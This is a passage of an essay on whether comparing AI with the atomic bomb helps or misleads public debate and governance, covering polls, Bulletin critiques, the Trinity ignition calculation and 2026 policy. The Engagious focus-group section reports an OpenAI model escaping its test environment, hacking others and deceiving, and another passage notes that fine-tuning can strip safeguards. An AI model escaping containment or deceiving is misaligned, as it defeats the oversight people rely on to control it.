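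Mecklin did not really answer the question, and his summary makes Goudarzi's story sound milder than it was, since Goudarzi had suggested that it might be time "to put the brakes on". The *Bulletin*'s founders went public after the bomb existed, and they had no company whose value rose with the bomb's reputation. Altman signed a warning about a technology he was still developing and selling. That is a good reason to examine his motives more closely than theirs. It does not justify dismissing everyone who warns about something they helped to make, because that would rule out the *Bulletin* as well.

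A warning can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that had called such warnings "fearmongering", relies on the basic risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The speaker's motives don't affect that calculation, though they are a reason to get the probability estimate from someone else.

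### Tragic geniuses

Vice based its claim that AI's builders had missed the point of *Oppenheimer* mainly on two tweets. Altman wrote that he had hoped the film would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". He wanted somebody to make a film that would, and thought *The Social Network*, about the founding of Facebook, had done the same for start-up founders. Andrej Karpathy, then also at OpenAI, had hoped for a true-story "Avengers of Science", but still thought it was a good film with a different focus. Vice considered Altman's reaction a grotesque misreading of a film about a weapon that "melts flesh from bone", and noted that *The Social Network* is not an inspiring film either. The article ends with the worry that people who say they are building a new atom bomb see "only the great, and none of the terrible".

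These tweets are odd evidence for a charge of *tragic* genius, because both men wanted less tragedy and seem to have wanted a film about heroes. That may be vain, but wishing for more physicists is fairly harmless, and Altman had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI only two months before. He was also talking about the effect of *The Social Network* on founders, which could be real whatever the filmmakers intended.

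Marc Andreessen, an AI enthusiast and co-founder of a16z, made the remark that does fit the charge. In a June 2023 essay arguing that AI would save the world, Andreessen (2023) recalls what the mathematician John von Neumann supposedly said about Oppenheimer's remorse, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen applies this to AI researchers who say they are afraid of their own work. He argues that this lets them call the work enormously important without openly boasting.

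Sincere guilt and vain guilt look much the same from outside, which weakens this diagnosis. It is most persuasive about people who announce their dread and carry on as before, and less so about Hinton, who left his job. Andreessen is also not a neutral judge. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures TIME took from The Information, and his own claims for the technology are no more modest than those of the people he mocks. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the editor Scott Rosenberg notes that optimists and pessimists both see AI as unimaginably powerful, a self-serving view that puts their work "at the center of the universe".

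The comparison with Oppenheimer adds its own distortion by focusing on one man. The film tells the story of a huge project mainly through its most famous scientist. When a magazine casts a chief executive in that role, it draws attention away from the investors, engineers and customers around him. Even a hostile portrait does this, because it still puts him at the center. Posner's version of the analogy largely avoids the problem because it is about the scientists and engineers who work for these executives.

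### An unstoppable technology

Goudarzi wrote that artificial intelligence "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami", over which people have little control. Much of the industry's talk conflicts with this view, including Altman's statement that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would.

People can, however, believe that the technology is unstoppable without trusting its makers. In an essay for a16z, Erik Torenberg reads the end of *Oppenheimer* as showing that everything which followed the bomb "became inevitable once the technology was built", and he uses this to argue for control by the state rather than the makers. The third claim therefore confuses believing in inevitability with trusting the makers. Accepting inevitability does narrow the debate, in Torenberg's argument as much as in Altman's, because people stop asking whether to build the technology and argue about who should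 control it.

In Senate testimony, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2023) said that AI "is not a single technology, but many", and that many of its uses do not affect anyone's basic liberties. Where AI does affect people's liberties and opportunities, she argued, a democracy cannot justly subject them to it without giving them a say. Comparing AI with a single weapon makes it harder to see this variety and the possibility of accepting some uses while refusing others. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University in Sweden, also discussed with the Carnegie Council how people might resist Silicon Valley's narratives of inevitability and regain some agency.

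It is hard to tell whether the public feels powerless. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters may have answered this way because they feel powerless, or because they only half believe what they told the pollster.

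### What audiences make of the warnings

Nobody seems to have tested the Oppenheimer analogy on an audience, but researchers have tested extinction warnings, and the largest study goes against Bender's claim that they are a distraction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, others read items about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The second experiment found some evidence that they made people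 think such harms would be less serious, but the third, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence of what readers think just after seeing a headline. But Bender's complaint was partly about where companies direct the attention of journalists and lawmakers, and a survey of the public cannot settle that.

Survey results on whether the warnings move people to act are discouraging for those who issue them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 1,063 Americans to choose which of 18 messages about AI would make them most and least want to do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last. The test ranks messages against each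 other, so a low score does not mean that a message has no effect. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, which if anything makes the low ranking of existential risk more credible.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss why nuclear fear was once so effective. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could draw on pictures of Hiroshima and many people's own memories of bombed cities. AI has no equivalent images or memories, and the Oppenheimer analogy might be a way of borrowing them. It might also backfire. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that some respondents rejected the comparison with nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad"), and the researchers warned that comparisons with other major threats could provoke a backlash.

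The effect of the comparison also depends on who makes it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Most did not, and several said without prompting that it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it. The question cannot separate the effect of the nuclear comparison from people's feelings about Musk, but the responses give little support to the idea that such warnings make the people who issue them look like responsible guardians.

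Longer arguments do not obviously work better, at least on specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (summer 2026) reported on two rounds of focus groups in which participants rated a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to both groups. The researchers also changed other parts of the script,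 so the incident may not fully explain the shift, but most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified.

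## Does the comparison mislead about AI and how to govern it?

The comparison with the bomb is a poor guide to controlling AI by technical means, and a worse guide to estimating the chance of disaster. It is more useful for thinking about arms races and what scientists owe the public. These uses should be kept separate because the analogy suggests ready-made remedies, such as inspectors, export controls and an international agency. A remedy that works on uranium may do little about software. Nolan doubted that nuclear-style control would work for AI.

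### The Bulletin's range of views

In May 2023 the chief executive of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* co-wrote a *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". In 2024 the *Bulletin*, which has always printed conflicting views, published two articles by outside contributors who thought the analogy was largely wrong. Its editor, John Mecklin, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that experts differed over whether a superintelligent machine would ever exist. He said the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, the magazine's symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, had discussed those differences.

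Other *Bulletin* writers worry about how AI could affect the use of nuclear weapons, a concern that even people who reject the analogy completely can share. The 2024 Clock statement, as quoted by Common Dreams, warned that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could "pose a direct existential threat to humanity". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding them with information in a crisis and speeding up escalation.

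The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not seem to have published an article about the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" itself. The closest is Mecklin's interview with Nolan, which the magazine included in an 80th-anniversary selection from its archive (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

### Scarce chips, copyable models

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the *Bulletin*'s most detailed criticism of the analogy, begins by granting that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium extracted from spent reactor fuel, and an advanced AI model needs many specialised chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power. Governments can therefore monitor the chips, much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

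Klyman and Piliero think the important similarities end there. A nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so a country can have nuclear electricity without building the weapon. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. AI has no equivalent dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Klyman and Piliero probably overstate how firm the nuclear line is, since the centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and nobody has found a comparable measure for AI.

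Copying is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear technology. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, but once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop its spread. Users can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data.

Klyman and Piliero's last main objection is that firms build far more AI than governments do. In 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. The US government owned the Manhattan Project, whereas no government has a monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge behind AI. This difference is also why a16z's imaginary bomb company sounds absurd for 1945. The objection differs from the one about copying because a legislature could change who controls AI, whereas software will always be easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero's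 complaint that AI "isn't highly regulated" also describes a political choice rather than the technology.

### Rules for behaviour

Klyman and Piliero argue that even if governments cannot contain a technology, they can still restrain how states use it. Their first model is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Neither country could stop the other from acquiring the ability to hack, so the pledge covered only the use of that ability. They propose a similar joint statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, which are covert state campaigns to sway foreign opinion.

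The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise restricted dangerous conduct, such as operating too close to the other side's ships, rather than the ships themselves, so it did not go out of date when the ships improved. It also required each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could give similar notice of AI accidents or of the start of a very large training run.

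They borrow the rule that a state is responsible for what its companies do from the Outer Space Treaty. A government responsible for a catastrophe caused by one firm would have a reason to supervise all of its firms. Their domestic proposal, borrowed from biosecurity, is that companies should assess the risks of an advanced model in a secure facility before releasing it, as laboratories do before dangerous work on pathogens.

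These suggestions are sensible, but they all depend on each side being able to notice when the other breaks a promise about its behaviour, and the features that make models hard to contain also make their use hard to observe. A propaganda campaign written by AI may go unnoticed in a way that a warship sailing too close would not. Klyman and Piliero acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has no global agency for inspection and enforcement.

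Their proposals still draw on nuclear policy. The Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons in space, and they also recommend copying the American decision to share with the Soviet Union permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. They want a similar safety device for AI, one that a country would be glad to see its rival adopt. They object mainly to the part of nuclear policy that tries to stop others from getting a technology.

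### One analogy among 55

Klyman and Piliero cite *AI is Like…* (2023), a survey of 55 analogies for AI by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, to show how many other comparisons are available. Maas sorts the analogies by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. He lists nuclear weapons among the uses, as an example of a "critical strategic asset". According to Maas, this framing draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology. Comparing AI with electricity draws attention to industry and inequality, and calling it a mirror of humanity draws attention to bias.

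Maas does not think an analogy can be strictly wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But he warns that choosing any one analogy hides the alternatives and can attribute features to a technology that it lacks. He also describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law enforcement. If the nuclear analogy works similarly, it influences opinion on AI policy but does not determine it.

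The comparison may change who gets a say over AI. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) objects that talk of catastrophe makes AI a national security matter on a par with the bomb, and so puts it out of reach of what he calls "a meddlesome public". Unlike the hype objection, which is about sales, his complaint is about secrecy. He reads the American intelligence agencies as saying that AI mostly magnifies existing threats, which would be a reason to leave it to ordinary politics.

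### Nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack keep the nuclear comparison in the other critical article of 2024, *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They think AI is less like a nuclear war than a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any explosion. They object that the 2023 extinction statement encourages people to picture a sudden, total catastrophe, as the public did early in the Cold War, before scientists understood these slower effects. The harms they see from AI spread through systems everyone depends on, as disinformation sows distrust, social media algorithms polarise people, and synthetic media weaken a shared sense of reality.

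In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) also expected a slower harm, in which people lose their sense of what makes them human.

The nuclear-winter version better explains why a society might fail to notice the damage until late. But a nuclear winter follows a war, which everybody would notice and a few leaders could refuse to start. The disruption that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe has no such trigger. Their examples also don't rule out a sudden catastrophe, since a society could suffer years of disinformation and then an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Their title refers only to *today's* threat, which was a reasonable limit in February 2024.

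They also worry that thinking of AI in all-or-nothing terms will reproduce the reasoning behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the nuclear arms race, which was that almost any risk taken to win is justified if losing means annihilation.

### Did anyone calculate the risk?

Nolan's favourite episode, the fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, is a good test of how far the comparison holds. Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that the bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy they released might then heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

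In the film, Oppenheimer discusses this with Albert Einstein. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that Einstein knew little about such reactions. Oppenheimer actually took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton in Michigan. Compton was an expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low.

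Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after the test. They compared two rates, because a fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it.

They chose assumptions about the energy gained that favoured ignition. They assumed that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most it could yield. Nobody had measured how readily such nuclei fuse, so in one version of the calculation they ignored the electrical repulsion between the nuclei and used the full geometric size of the nucleus as the target. To estimate the energy lost, they calculated how fast the nuclei would pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. These X-rays pass through air, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

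They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Ignition requires a value below 1, and they found it stayed above 1 at every temperature. But it shrank as the air grew hotter, which they found disquieting. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their lowest figure, "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature".

The safety margin at the Trinity test was much larger than 1.6. That figure applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a nuclear explosion heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees. According to the 1946 report, only bombs far bigger than any then under consideration could reach the dangerous range. Even with those, electrons would lose further energy to light, providing an additional safety factor, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The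 Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The three physicists still wanted more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, although for security reasons nobody told them directly why the answer mattered. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

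In the film, Oppenheimer tells General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero". Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* describes the risk in that scene as "non-zero". Both descriptions are defensible, because without measurements nobody could rule out igniting the atmosphere. But the scene makes the decision sound like a gamble, when the physicists had a specific mechanism for ignition in mind and good reasons to think it wouldn't work.

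Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no agreed mechanism of catastrophe and so no pair of rates to compare. Columbia Journalism Review explains that the organisers of the extinction statement kept it to 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. An AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of human extinction is making a considered judgement, and another expert with the same evidence may reasonably say 1% or 50%. Teller and his colleagues could make every doubtful assumption err in the dangerous direction and check that the air still would not burn. AI developers cannot do this because they do not know which assumptions would err in that direction.

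This is no reason to think the danger from AI is small. If anything, the Los Alamos physicists had better grounds for going ahead than AI developers have, at least on this question. The atmospheric story may be more useful as an example of a standard of proof that AI companies have yet to meet than as evidence, as some people cite it, that scientists will gamble with the planet.

### Responsibility and arms races

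The analogy has a respectable defence that does not depend on this physics. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, makes it in a Scientific American opinion piece on Oppenheimer, arguing from how governments behaved after the United States did not take Oppenheimer's advice. The harms he lists include cancers among people in New Mexico, the Marshall Islands and the Navajo Nation after uranium mining and atmospheric tests, and several occasions when nuclear war nearly started by mistake.

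An arms race requires rivals who fear falling behind, and it can happen as easily with software as with plutonium. Klyman and Piliero list arms races and great-power competition among the things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common. They also note that AI's advantages "don't plateau". This difference may make the nuclear precedent too reassuring, because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, while nobody knows of a point at which a better AI system stops being worth having.

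When Markey discusses misuse by individuals, he switches analogies without saying so. He writes that AI that spreads dangerous knowledge could become the "computerized equivalent of an assault weapon", with which one person could do enormous harm. This comparison fits a technology anyone can copy much better than the bomb does. His proposal to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons does not depend on any analogy.

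People have drawn conflicting lessons from the history of the arms race, which weakens this defence. Markey takes that history as a reason to negotiate, while Alexander Karp of Palantir drew on the same years to argue for building AI weapons quickly. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's fear about all-or-nothing thinking applies here, because a warning that AI is the next atomic bomb may persuade a government that it has to develop AI first.

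In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, a newspaper opinion piece from July 2023, Kim and Lesher object that duty and patriotism drove the nuclear scientists, whereas greed drives AI. This is too generous to Los Alamos, which kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered, and it overgeneralizes about AI researchers. Even if they were right about motives, that would affect how much sympathy the builders deserve more than what they owe everyone else. People who endanger others for profit surely have at least as much to answer for as people who do it to win a war.

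### How the 2024 objections look now

The objection about copying has held up well. Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. Anyone can download, copy and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI reports a longer gap for hacking skill, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

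The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Trinity. Rules that bind only the leading American laboratories might therefore gain months rather than the years that nuclear secrecy gained. The true gap is probably wider than Raschka's figure, which omits the laboratories' unreleased models, but the companies decide whether to keep those models secret.

Private firms also still lead, and the US government has so far negotiated with them. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures resemble the risk assessments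 that Klyman and Piliero wanted governments to require, but the companies' commitments are voluntary.

Some of the companies' leaders now want requirements too. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, outside evaluators inside the laboratories and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) distrusted how quickly nearly everyone agreed. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (2023), he had compared AI with both nuclear and biological weapons and thought it almost certain that nobody could devise an international framework within six months.

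Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further and asks for legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Whatever the motives behind it, the plan is closer to nuclear licensing than to the rules of conduct that Klyman and Piliero preferred, because it would control what companies may build. It could work only while few companies can afford the chips, and that scarcity is the one important similarity to the bomb that Klyman and Piliero granted. The plan would not recall a model that people have already downloaded.
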